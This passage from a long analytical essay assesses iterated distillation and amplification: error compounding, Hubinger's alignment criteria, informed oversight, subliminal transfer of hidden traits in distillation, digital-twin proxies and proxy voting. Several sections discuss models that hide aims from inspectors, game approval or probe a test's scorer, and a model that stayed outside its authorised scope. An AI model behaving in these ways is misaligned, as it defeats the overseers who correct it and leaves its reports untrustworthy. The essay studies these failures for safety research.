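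One group would read whatever it liked for a fixed number of hours. A second would judge a debate. A third would split the work to a depth of one, two and then three layers, in the same total number of human hours. Its members would choose the splits themselves, after some training, because the experiments with GPT-5-mini and Gemini did not test that part of IDA. The main measure would be how many bad reviews each group rejected, with a separate count of the good ones it rejected by mistake. Some of the bad reviews should come from a model trying to hide the route, since honest mistakes may be easier to find.

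If the third group caught more bad reviews than the others, and caught still more with each added layer, that would be strong evidence that the assumption holds for this kind of task. The researchers could then train a new model on the group's judgements, repeat the process for several rounds, and use the answer key only to measure progress. A rising score would show that people can teach a model something they could neither do nor judge as a whole. The 2018 experiments showed this with a program in H's place, but no one has yet shown it with people.

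A negative result would be harder to interpret, because supporters could always say that a better split might exist. It would be more convincing if it recurred with trained participants, sessions of a day or a week instead of ten minutes, and several unrelated kinds of task. If splitting still caught no more errors than people working on the whole problem for the same number of hours, a developer would have no reason to prefer IDA's training signal for those tasks, even if an ideal tree of people might do better.

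## Whether a trained copy keeps the overseer's intent

Even if people are good at splitting hard tasks, and the team of H and the AI copies gives sound answers in every round, IDA still has to train a fast model on those answers. The inductive argument holds only if that model learns the team's aim as well as its answers.

Distillation can go wrong in three ways, which the transport planner's comparison of a tram line and a bus line can illustrate:

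- Ordinary error: the new model gets the working life of a bus wrong. It has no aim of its own, but the next round builds on its mistake.
- A different aim: the model learns to give whichever answer the planner will accept most readily. On the training questions this was always the most accurate answer too, so training could not separate the two aims.
- Hidden reasons: the model recommends the bus line and the team agrees. The team cannot tell whether the model weighed the costs or recommended buses because such answers had earned high ratings before.

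Checking each answer several times reduces ordinary error. It does nothing about a different aim, because every copy of the model has it.

### How errors add up

An answer from A[4] has 11,111 human steps behind it. Suppose each step fails independently with probability *ε* = 0.001, and that a single failure spoils the answer. The chance that no step fails is

(1 − 0.001)^11,111 ≈ 0.000015

or about 1.5 in 100,000. Someone who gets 999 steps in 1,000 right is a very careful worker, yet a tree of her copies would almost never finish without a failure.

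With reliability amplification, a majority vote of three copies goes wrong only if at least two of them fail:

3*ε*²(1 − *ε*) + *ε*³ = 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³ ≈ 0.000003

Over 11,111 steps, the chance of any failure falls to about 3%.

The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because most mistakes in a real tree, such as a rounding error in the fuel bill, wouldn't change the conclusion. Christiano is more concerned about steps at which a copy stops trying to help. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and hopes that a group of his copies could reduce this to one day in a billion. The formula above gives about three days in a trillion for just three copies, so he is assuming that real groups vote much less effectively than this.

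Voting among copies is harder on open-ended work because there is no single right answer to vote for. Three good copies might write three different reports, and each would have to recognise whether the others' reports are sound. If one possible report in a hundred is bad and the sound copies cannot tell which, voting never gets the failure rate below 1%. Long projects are harder still, because if the group adopts one copy's opening move, the other two may not understand the plan well enough to take over when that copy fails.

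Failures can also spread from one model to the next. Kim, the reluctant thief in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, becomes more likely to steal again after the first theft. In IDA, the next model trains on the team's output, so it can learn a failure as if it were part of the job.

Random errors do less damage if the team rates answers instead of writing them. A team that misjudges 1% of cases at random shifts the average reward for any kind of answer by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a terrible answer still scores far below a good one. But averaging removes only random mistakes. If the team consistently overrates confident reports, the model will learn to write them.

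The same limit applies to voting. Suppose a tenth of the failures come from inputs that mislead every copy, such as a table that gives costs in thousands under a heading that says millions. Voting almost eliminates the other nine tenths but leaves the shared failures at 0.0001 per step. The chance of at least one failure in the tree is about 68%, and adding more voters cannot reduce it below about 67%. Copies of one model share their training, so they probably share many of their mistakes.

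### Hubinger's four criteria

A wrong aim is a shared failure of a more serious kind. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, examined how well amplification guards against it as part of a wider comparison. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judges each proposal by four criteria:

- Outer alignment: would people like a model that was trying to do perfectly on the training objective?
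- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that is trying to achieve that objective?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford this kind of training without losing the lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the work that people want advanced AI to do?

When the model learns by imitation, outer alignment depends on HCH, the endless tree of people. Hubinger hopes that all the optimisation would come from those people, since the designers can control what they do. He accepts, though, that the people might carry out a harmful policy by accident or on purpose.

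If the model instead learns to win approval, the limit is a different tree, in which people alternate with models. Each model learns to win the approval of a person who consults another model, which learns to win the approval of a person lower down. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is aligned, since any of the models might game the approval it receives. He says the limit is HCH again, however, if the approval score measures how close the model's answer is to the one the person would have given before seeing it.

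For inner alignment, he proposes that the team inspect the new model every time it replaces the old one as H's assistant. The team would use interpretability tools, which partly reveal what happens inside a network, and would try to provoke bad behaviour. It would mainly look for deception, in which a model with another aim behaves well because it is being examined. The team is always at least as strong as anything the model has learned to imitate, but the model might become stronger than the team by finding a more compact way to do the team's work. Hubinger thinks the method cannot be competitive without this kind of compression. Even a model weaker than the team could escape detection if hiding an aim is easier than finding one.

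It may be easier to check for a simpler property that rules out deception. Hubinger suggests myopia, in which a model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and ignores the answer's effects. A model without this property might give H simpler and less useful help to make her answers easier to predict. The planner would get vague estimates of maintenance costs, none of which would look dishonest on its own, and would write a vague conclusion that the model would score well for predicting.

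Developers could include the team's verdict in the training itself instead of inspecting the model between rounds. The model would learn both to imitate the team and to reduce the team's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Hubinger calls this relaxed adversarial training. It could steer the model away from deception before any develops, but it could also teach the model to pass the inspection without having the property the team is checking for.

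Approval training directly rewards the model for getting H to approve, which makes it more likely that the model will hide facts from her or obscure its own workings. But it may also produce more helpful assistants, and therefore a stronger team of inspectors.

Hubinger expected imitation of human language, including images and video, to be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Training could still become uncompetitive if no model ever passed the inspection. He thought training models with approval might be more efficient than with imitation.

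An imitator's performance depends on HCH, so it would suffer if trees of people cannot reproduce the flashes of insight that hard problems need. Training on approval might avoid this limit, but if a model's bad ideas are convincing and take years to fail, the system will look better than it is.

Hubinger's example of a successful predictor was GPT-2, so his guesses about competitiveness are dated, but his comparison of imitation and approval as training signals still applies. He argues that approval, which Christiano prefers, has a weaker case for outer alignment and gives the model more incentive to deceive.

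### Seeing why the model acted

To reward a model, the team has to know what it is rewarding. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent, B, overseeing a weaker agent, A. A produces an action *y* and receives a reward B(*y*), which is meant to make A do its best by B's standard, U. This works if B(*y*) is an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict where B's estimate is wrong. Doing its best by U would then earn A as much reward as it can get.

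An overseer more intelligent than the model A can still misjudge its output *y*, because A has information about how it produced *y* that the overseer may lack. Suppose the model copies three pages of its cost comparison from an old report on another city. The team overseeing it may be much more capable, but to discover the copying, the team would have to search every report the model has processed. If the team doesn't find the source, it rewards plagiarism as original analysis.

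Nguyen's summary of Christiano's agenda describes two problems that an uninformed team could miss. The model might be aiming for an unwelcome consequence of its action that the team has not noticed. It might also do something good for a bad reason, such as gaining trust to abuse later. The team could not detect the second problem by inspecting the action alone, because there is nothing wrong with the action.

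The danger also depends on what the model gains by exploiting the overseer's blind spots. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a main system is more likely to exploit an AI helper if the helper directly supplies its training signal or if the main system understands its own situation, and less likely if it is trained towards a goal largely independent of the helper's output. The same piece counts IDA as a best case, in which developers might be able to steer the optimisation away from inputs that could fool the helper. This seems plausible when the model is trained by imitation, but when it is trained on approval, the AI copies help set the reward, so the model has a direct incentive to find their weaknesses.

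Christiano's other safeguard is to search for situations in which a model behaves badly. This becomes adversarial training when the model also trains on what the search finds. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that the method targets models that do well on their training data but would behave unacceptably on some input after release. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes a smaller-scale experiment in which the task was to continue a story without injuring anyone. A classifier filtered a language model's suggested continuations, and human adversaries, some using a software tool, looked for injuries the classifier missed.

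Such a search never shows that it has found every failure. Suppose the first failure takes two seconds to find and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. A year of searching would find 23 failures, and ten years would find only 27. Millions of people using the system could trigger the 28th by chance.

Interpretability might make the search easier. Christiano argues that making a harmful plan takes intelligence, and that training makes a network intelligent only in the parts that do something on the training data. A model that would betray its overseer under unusual conditions should therefore rely on machinery that also runs during training, where an inspector could study it. The inspector would still need a deep understanding of the network to distinguish its ordinary planning from planning it might one day misuse, and Christiano again relies on the amplified team for that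 understanding.

Using the inspectors' findings also carries a risk. If developers repeatedly train away every warning sign they find, the surviving models may be those with problems nobody can detect. Christiano advises developers who are unsure of their methods to treat finding a warning sign as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Formal verification would go further by proving that no input makes the model behave badly. It needs an exact definition of bad behavior, which nobody can write for a job like advising a city. A trusted model of H could in principle replace that definition, since it would yield a trusted model of the first team. Each verified model could then help verify the next. None of these remedies is guaranteed to work. Christiano has said that if systems built with existing techniques prove impossible to align, one of the most likely reasons is the difficulty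 of ruling out rare catastrophic failures.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Experiments on language models now test distillation directly, and in some, the student model inherits traits that nobody could find in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and call it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated and extended their work with models of up to eight billion parameters in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

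The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that is not a properly formatted list and train a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student starts from the same original model as the teacher but never sees the instruction. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the instruction. When asked for a favourite animal, the first student names the teacher's favourite more often than the control does.

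van der Weijden and colleagues also tried politicians. One student based on the Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for its control. The effect was weaker when the teacher continued chess openings, and almost absent in a Ministral model. For a few animals it ran backwards: students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named them less often. The effect is therefore real but hard to predict.

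A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling the animal-lover's numbers from the control's, where 0.5 is guessing. An overseer who read all 10,000 examples would presumably do no better. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that filtering data by its meaning may not control which traits a student inherits. This matters for IDA because H's main protection is reading the copies' answers before using them.

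Harmful traits can also pass from teacher to student in this way, and more data makes them clearer. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to be evil and had it generate examples unrelated to that trait. They then asked students trained on different amounts of these examples 300 questions.

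| Training examples | Unsafe answers, according to AI judges | Unsafe answers, according to human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 | 33.7% | 38.0% |

In Dong and colleagues' experiments on animal preferences, a small dataset often transmitted only an approximate version of the trait, so a teacher that loved tigers might produce a student that favoured lions. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's own favourite gained the most for only two of 16 animals. With 40,000, it did so for 14. In a separate test, they kept the total amount of training constant and found that the effect grew with the number of different examples.

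A developer who tested a small pilot dataset could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale. IDA would use datasets at the larger end of this range, because H′ is meant to produce far more training examples than H could write.

Approval might seem safer than imitation, since the student never copies the teacher's words. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They misaligned a teacher by training it on bad advice or other harmful answers in one narrow area, then used it to train students on harmless prompts. Some students imitated the teacher's answers. Others learned through on-policy distillation, in which they wrote their own answers and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each word fragment.

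The students inherited misalignment in both conditions, and inherited more of it when the teacher only scored their words. The training prompts affected how much they inherited, while the teacher determined where it showed most. This is evidence against the idea that an overseer can make distillation safe by choosing harmless questions. It is weaker evidence against approval as Christiano means it, because the probabilities a teacher assigns to each fragment convey its habits in great detail, whereas H and her assistants would give a considered rating of a whole answer.

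A teacher's scores can also train a student to do something that the teacher does not do itself. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines two teacher-student pairs. In one, the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points and its behaviour came to match the teacher's. In the other, the teacher's scores favoured overlong, repetitive answers, and the student learned to produce those instead of learning to reason like the teacher. The fault lay in the scores, since the student had fitted them faithfully. A well-meaning team could cause the same problem if its ratings reward answers that it would never write.

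Interpretability research has explained part of how a teacher model passes hidden traits to a student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that instructing a teacher to love an animal has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed pattern, a steering vector, to its internal activity. A student trained on numbers generated by that teacher acquires a similar pattern. Removing the pattern from the teacher before it generated the numbers almost completely prevented the trait from passing on. Reversing the corresponding change in a trained student eliminated more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

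This is encouraging for informed oversight, because examining the model's internals revealed a trait that could not be found by reading its output. But the researchers knew which trait to look for. Blank and colleagues also saw the trait transfer only under low-rank training, which saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters, so the result may not apply if a developer retrains the whole model.

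Their explanation fits the finding that traits pass most reliably between models with a common origin, since different models represent the same concept with different patterns. Traits can also pass between models without a common origin. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which this happened when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects, and Dong and colleagues also found weaker, noisier transfer between model families.

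IDA would normally meet the condition for strong transfer, because the assistants on the team and the next model belong to the same line of models. Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher restored alignment in misaligned students, so answers may also transmit a good disposition without mentioning it. The risk is that they transmit a flaw in the assistants that H cannot see. H writes or approves the final answers in IDA, which might dilute whatever the assistants transmit, but these experiments had no person in her position.

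They also cover only one round of distillation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) leaves open whether traits persist through several rounds. In the formula for drifting values, this depends on *c*, the share of an old error that survives each round. If *c* is close to 1 for hidden traits, even a faint trait could reach the last model intact.

### What the newest models show

No developer used the full IDA scheme to train the models in these experiments or the recent commercial models below. The models' behaviour is only indirect evidence about IDA, because it shows what other training methods produce and how well developers can detect it.

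In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test the month before. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Training that taught the agents to care about scores would explain this behaviour, but they could also have investigated the scorer as a step towards some other goal. One way to find out, based on Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention, would be to guarantee the agents a top score and see whether they still investigate the scorer.

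OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Reading what a model writes while it works on a problem takes less effort than any other form of informed oversight. If this writing becomes less informative as models improve, the team in IDA would have to rely more on interpretability, which is less mature.

Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised. The tests exposed this problem before the public release, but they also showed that one of the best-resourced developers had not reliably trained a basic part of corrigibility into a highly capable model.

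The most hopeful recent evidence is a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which automated researchers, AI systems doing the work of alignment researchers, mitigated all ten of the alignment failures it targeted. This supports Christiano's hope that AI systems can help correct the flaws of other AI systems. But those failures were already known, and mitigating a failure may leave some of it in place. The team in IDA would also have to discover flaws that nobody has described, in a model that may have learned to hide them, using assistants that may have the same flaws.

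## How closely a model can stand in for one person

If a proxy does H's work in the IDA loop, the system can depart from her intent before distillation starts, because the proxy may not judge as she would. Researchers have measured how well language models predict individual people's responses, mostly with surveys and social science experiments. Many call a model given detailed data about one person a "digital twin".

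### What the 85% measures

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions. They then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. They also took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate each person, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

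The model gave the participant's own answer to 68.85% of the GSS questions. Participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later. The widely quoted 85% is the first figure divided by the second:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The model therefore got about 69% of the answers right, or 85% of the rate at which participants matched their own answers. On that relative scale, random guessing would score 33%, and a model given only a participant's age, gender, race and politics scored 71%. The interview-based model closed about half the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency.

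A model can also score above 100%. Suppose someone would answer yes to a question on 80% of days. Their answers on two separate days agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. A proxy could in principle predict H's usual judgement better than she reproduces it herself, which would be useful in an overseer.

In the economic games, where participants decided how much money to keep, share or invest, the model's errors were about as large with the interview as with demographic information alone. This is a reason for caution about using a proxy to act for someone, because the games came closest to measuring what people do.

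### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They based their twins on Twin-2K-500, a public dataset built at Columbia University. It covers 2,058 people with more than 500 answers each, according to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026). The topics included personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and common reasoning biases.

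In an earlier test on questions held back from the same dataset, the twins' accuracy was 88% of the participants' own consistency. But the test did not compare the twins with a model given only demographic facts, and it used well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in the language model's training data.

Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes registered in advance. The topics ranged from sharing news articles to attitudes towards hiring algorithms. In total, 1,784 people took part in at least one study. The language model GPT-4.1 read each person's earlier answers and then answered the same new questions.

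They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If someone chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, accuracy was 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each outcome.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
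|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1, nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1, 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1, more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers added 0.014 to the accuracy of a model given no information about the person, but only 0.002 to that of a model given 14 demographic facts, a difference small enough to be chance. The correlation improved more clearly, but only to 0.197, which is about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. Changing the settings or the underlying model, including a switch to Gemini 3 Pro, changed the results little. The best version reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

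The language model's limitations only partly explain the twins' weak predictions. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program on the same personal data, plus other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 such answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins had none of these answers, yet they matched the program's performance with about 180. This suggests that the twins used their data reasonably well, but that 500 answers about a person are surprisingly little help in predicting that person's next answer.

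### Ranking people and predicting one of them

More data can greatly improve the correlation between twins' predictions and people's answers while barely changing accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, and a model given their full data predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so the models are equally accurate, but only the second ranks the two people correctly. One of the 19 studies found a similar pattern on this question, where full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

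Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but theirs compared each person's pattern of answers across several questions with the model's pattern. A model can score well on this measure without capturing what distinguishes the person, because most people share much of the pattern. In a 2026 revision of their paper, simulations that used interviews or surveys had correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 within each person for choices in games, but the correlation across people within each game was only 0.11.

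A proxy for H has to reach her verdict on each piece of work, not rank her against other people, so accuracy matters more here, provided there is a good baseline. Almost any transport planner would reject a cost comparison that leaves out maintenance, so a proxy for one planner could reject it too without capturing anything specific to her. The informative cases are those where her verdict differs from the typical planner's.

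The revision offers evidence that personal data can improve predictions in such cases. When simulations based on interviews or surveys gave a different answer from the one the model gave with no personal information, they matched the participant 62% to 67% of the time. The generic answer was right in at most 25% of those cases.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues compared the twins' errors with earlier findings about simulated people and identified five systematic distortions:

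- Insufficient individuation: the twins differed from each other less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale, against 0.252).
- Stereotyping: the answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of a model that knew only demographic facts.
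- Representation bias: accuracy was lower for people with less education or lower incomes. It was also lower for people whose politics or religious attendance were far from the middle.
- Ideological bias: the twins trusted other people more than their originals did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and objected less to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew facts that the people did not know, and avoided some common mistakes in reasoning.

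There was an exception to the last distortion. People tend to stay with an option already selected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment, probably because they had learned its published result in training, but not in a new one. A proxy could likewise pass a test of textbook cases and still misjudge new ones.

Some of these distortions would be worse in an overseer than in an opinion poll. In one study, the twins rated creative ideas lower because the ideas came from humans. A proxy with that bias would favour AI work over human work in every comparison. Hyper-rationality may be less of a problem, since H would presumably be glad if her proxy made fewer arithmetic mistakes, as long as its goals still matched hers. The uneven accuracy matters more when many people's proxies decide something together.

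The biases also vary with the model and the data. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a summary of the Columbia research, reports that richer descriptions of people made simulated outcomes more progressive. In their revision, Park and colleagues found almost no political shift.

### Newer models and trained weights

For the revision, Park and colleagues repeated their simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They removed 27 GSS questions that were too similar to questions in the interview and added a version that also received the participant's other survey answers. The table shows accuracy on the remaining 150 questions.

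| Predictor | Matches the person's answer | Share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Claude, interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Claude, interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Conventional program trained on others' answers | 72.6% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, interview and surveys | 69.0% | 87% |
| Same Qwen model after fine-tuning | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

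Together, the interview and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between the model's accuracy with demographics alone and the person's own consistency. Across eight measures of distortion, they reduced the discrepancy from human answers by a median of 53.5%. They did not make the simulations less hyper-rational in the economic games, where no prompted simulation predicted a person's choices better than the average participant's choice did.

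These results are much better than Columbia's, but the questions may explain part of the difference. Predicting one GSS answer from a person's other GSS answers is easier than predicting how they will respond to a new study. Park and colleagues estimate that the interview contained an explicit answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four more. Like Columbia's twins, a proxy in the loop would often face questions that nobody has asked H before.

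Three members of the team have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but they revised the paper afterwards.

Gwern's plan for Guardian Angels depends on the claim that prompting is not enough and that a model's weights have to be trained on data from its principal. The Qwen experiment does not show that personal data has to go into the weights, although fine-tuning raised accuracy by 6.2 points and took a fairly small model past a prompted Claude. All the participants shared the same added weights, which had been trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. This training taught the model how to infer survey answers from an interview, but its information about the individual still came from the prompt. That personal data was essential,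 since fine-tuning with only demographic information reached just 62.2% accuracy.

Other attempts at fine-tuning were less successful. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Twin-2K-500 and got no better results overall than with the ordinary model. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) tested whether rehearsal conversations are more predictive when the twins talk more like their owners, and found that they were less predictive. In the second round, the plain twin scored 0.277. Adding weights lowered the score by 0.148, and steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity directly, lowered it by 0.273.

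The twins with added weights repeated whole sentences in about 70% of their conversations, compared with 6% for the plain twin, so poor training may explain much of the loss. Still, the result shows that sounding like someone is different from judging like them, and a principal who recognises her own voice in a proxy may trust its judgments more than she should.

A fair test of Gwern's claim would need comparisons like those in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026): a version with one set of added weights for everyone, one that adds examples from the user to the prompt, and others with separate weights for each user. It would also need far more data per person than these experiments had. Gwern's prototype learns from about a gigabyte of his text, whereas the average interview was about 6,500 words.

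### Whether "twin" is the right word

*Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the term "digital twin" misleads people. Engineers use it for a model that receives a continuous stream of data from the physical system it represents. A car's dashboard display qualifies, but a detailed, static three-dimensional model of the car does not. A language model that reads one old interview does not qualify either. Gwern's continual updates would come closer, though text is a much less complete record of a mind than sensor readings are of an engine.

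Annoni and colleagues require a model to be strongly similar to the person but not a perfect copy, since human twins differ too. They consider three kinds of similarity: behavioural, representational and phenomenal. Behavioural similarity, the least demanding, requires only that the person or someone who knows them would recognise the output as something the person could plausibly have said. They conclude that current systems achieve none of the three, and worry about misplaced trust when the stakes are high, as when a model predicts what treatment an incapacitated patient would want.

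IDA does not need the metaphor, because a proxy in the loop only has to predict H's judgements. But the behavioural standard is too weak even for this. The planner might recognise the style of a short, sceptical note as exactly her own, even though the note approves a report she would have rejected.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes a way to measure resemblance that makes the judge part of the definition. A judge tries to tell the person's output from the clone's, and the clone's score is

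*I* = 1 − |2 × accuracy − 1|

The clone scores 1 if the judge is right half the time, which is chance, and 0.5 if the judge is right three times in four. The score depends on who is judging and for how long, since a spouse will notice things that a stranger misses. Brunet points out that the 85% concerns questionnaires, so it covers only one aspect of how closely a model matches a particular person.

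He also expects that the hardest thing to copy will be how a person changes through events with lasting consequences, which shows only over a long time. This is less of a problem for IDA, whose copies work for one short session. They resemble what he calls a delegate, a partial clone with a limited task and lifespan.

### Testing a proxy as an overseer

Choosing a survey answer takes a few seconds and involves little besides the person's opinion. But in the loop, H has to decide what to ask, notice when two subanswers conflict, judge whether a long report is sound, and recognise when a task is beyond her. A model could do all of this badly even if it predicted her politics perfectly, and it could do it well while getting many of her survey answers wrong.

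To test how closely a model can stand in for one person, researchers could recruit people who judge reports for a living, such as transport planners, and have each of them work as H for several weeks. They would build a proxy of each participant from the record of that work and whatever else she was willing to share. Each participant would then judge new reports, some with planted flaws. Her proxy, a colleague's proxy, and the underlying model with no personal data would judge the same reports. Two weeks later, the participant would judge them again without seeing her first verdicts.

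The colleague's proxy is a control. If it agrees with the planner as often as her own proxy does, the proxies have learned what planners in general think. Researchers should score agreement separately on the reports where she and the generic model disagree, and count how many flawed reports each judge approves. They should also let each proxy run whole sessions, in which it chooses its own subquestions and receives some contradictory subanswers. They should then check its final answers against an answer key.

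The earlier stages would test the proxy only on ordinary work, not on answers that training has optimised to win its approval. The last stage should therefore be to train a model on the proxy's approval for several rounds and have the planner grade samples of the model's work. If the proxy's ratings keep rising while hers level off or fall, the model is exploiting differences between the proxy's judgement and hers. A proxy that agreed with her on 95% of ordinary reports could still fail this test. It would then be safe to use only for predictions that she checks often, not as a source of reward.

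## What happens when everyone's proxies vote and bargain

Christiano defined intent alignment for a single person, H. But a tram line affects thousands of residents who want different things, and a perfect proxy of the transport planner would not settle whose wishes should count. Several authors propose simulating many people, or giving each person a proxy, and having the simulations or proxies vote or bargain over the decision. The result then depends on how accurate each one is, whether their errors cancel out, and which rule combines their positions.

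### Voting until the result settles

The LessWrong writer SDM divides the task into finding out what each person prefers and combining those preferences. The first part is hard because people's behaviour reflects their beliefs and biases as well as their preferences. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that nobody can separate the three by observing behaviour without also making assumptions about what counts as a bias.

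SDM suggests learning from two sources, what a person does and what she approves of. The same preferences should underlie both, but many biases affect the two sources differently. For example, people favour the near future more strongly in their actions than in their stated preferences. Where the sources disagree, the system would treat the difference as evidence of bias and try to recover the preferences behind both. An early experiment would train one AI on people's behaviour and another on their stated preferences, then check whether the two AIs act differently.

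Suppose a resident says she supports bus lanes but drives to work every day. Driving might be a habit she would like to break, or she might praise buses only because her neighbours do. According to SDM, approval is typically less biased than action, or at least differently biased, but people would still have to label some examples of bias for the system. If a bias affected approval and action equally, the proxy would treat it as a preference.

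The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Learn a model of each person's preferences from her actions and approval, corrected for bias.
2. Use that model to create a proxy agent for her.
3. Have the proxies vote in repeated rounds, adjusting their votes as they learn.
4. Continue until there is an unambiguous winner.

SDM mentions amplifying the proxies only in a bracketed remark at the second step, "this step is where intent-aligned amplification can potentially occur", and gives no method for it. If the remark refers to IDA, each proxy would be trained in a loop with its own principal as H, and every weakness of the loop would apply to every voter.

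SDM repeats the vote because of two results about voting rules. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any rule under which three or more options can win sometimes rewards insincere voting, unless one voter decides everything. SDM would let the proxies vote strategically and look for a result they have no reason to disturb. The main evidence is an experiment, presented as a proof of concept, in which very simple learning agents behaved sensibly in a repeated voting game.

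A vote can settle without settling on the best compromise. Suppose 100 residents have to choose what to build on an empty site, and the option with the most votes wins:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Car park | Library | Park |
| 35 | Park | Library | Car park |
| 25 | Library | Park | Car park |

The car park leads the first round with 40 votes. If the library's 25 proxies then switch to the park, the park wins by 60 to 40, and no proxy can get a better result by changing its vote alone. Yet 65 of the 100 residents prefer the library to the park. If the park's proxies had switched to the library instead, the library would have won by 60 to 40, and that result would have been just as stable. The outcome depends on which proxies switch first, and that may be an accident of how the designers trained them.

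SDM doesn't claim that the method would find what humanity would want on reflection, because the designers decide in advance how the voting works and that everyone's preferences count equally. The proposal is more plausible at a smaller scale, for example for an AI that manages a hospital and has to weigh the wishes of a few hundred people.

### Simulating a citizens' panel

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a different approach in *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023). He distinguishes aligning an AI with one person's preferences from aligning it with a group's. For groups, he would train language models to imitate deliberative democracy, in which a small, randomly chosen set of citizens (a mini-public) studies a question, discusses it and decides.

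A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can take months. An AI company has to settle millions of small questions about values, such as how a chatbot should reply to someone who asks about abortion. Leike's procedure would answer them in four steps:

1. Collect questions on which reasonable people with the same information might disagree.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions with the help of AI assistants, and record what they say and decide. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and beliefs that shape her views.
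3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given her description of herself.
4. For a new question, run copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions.

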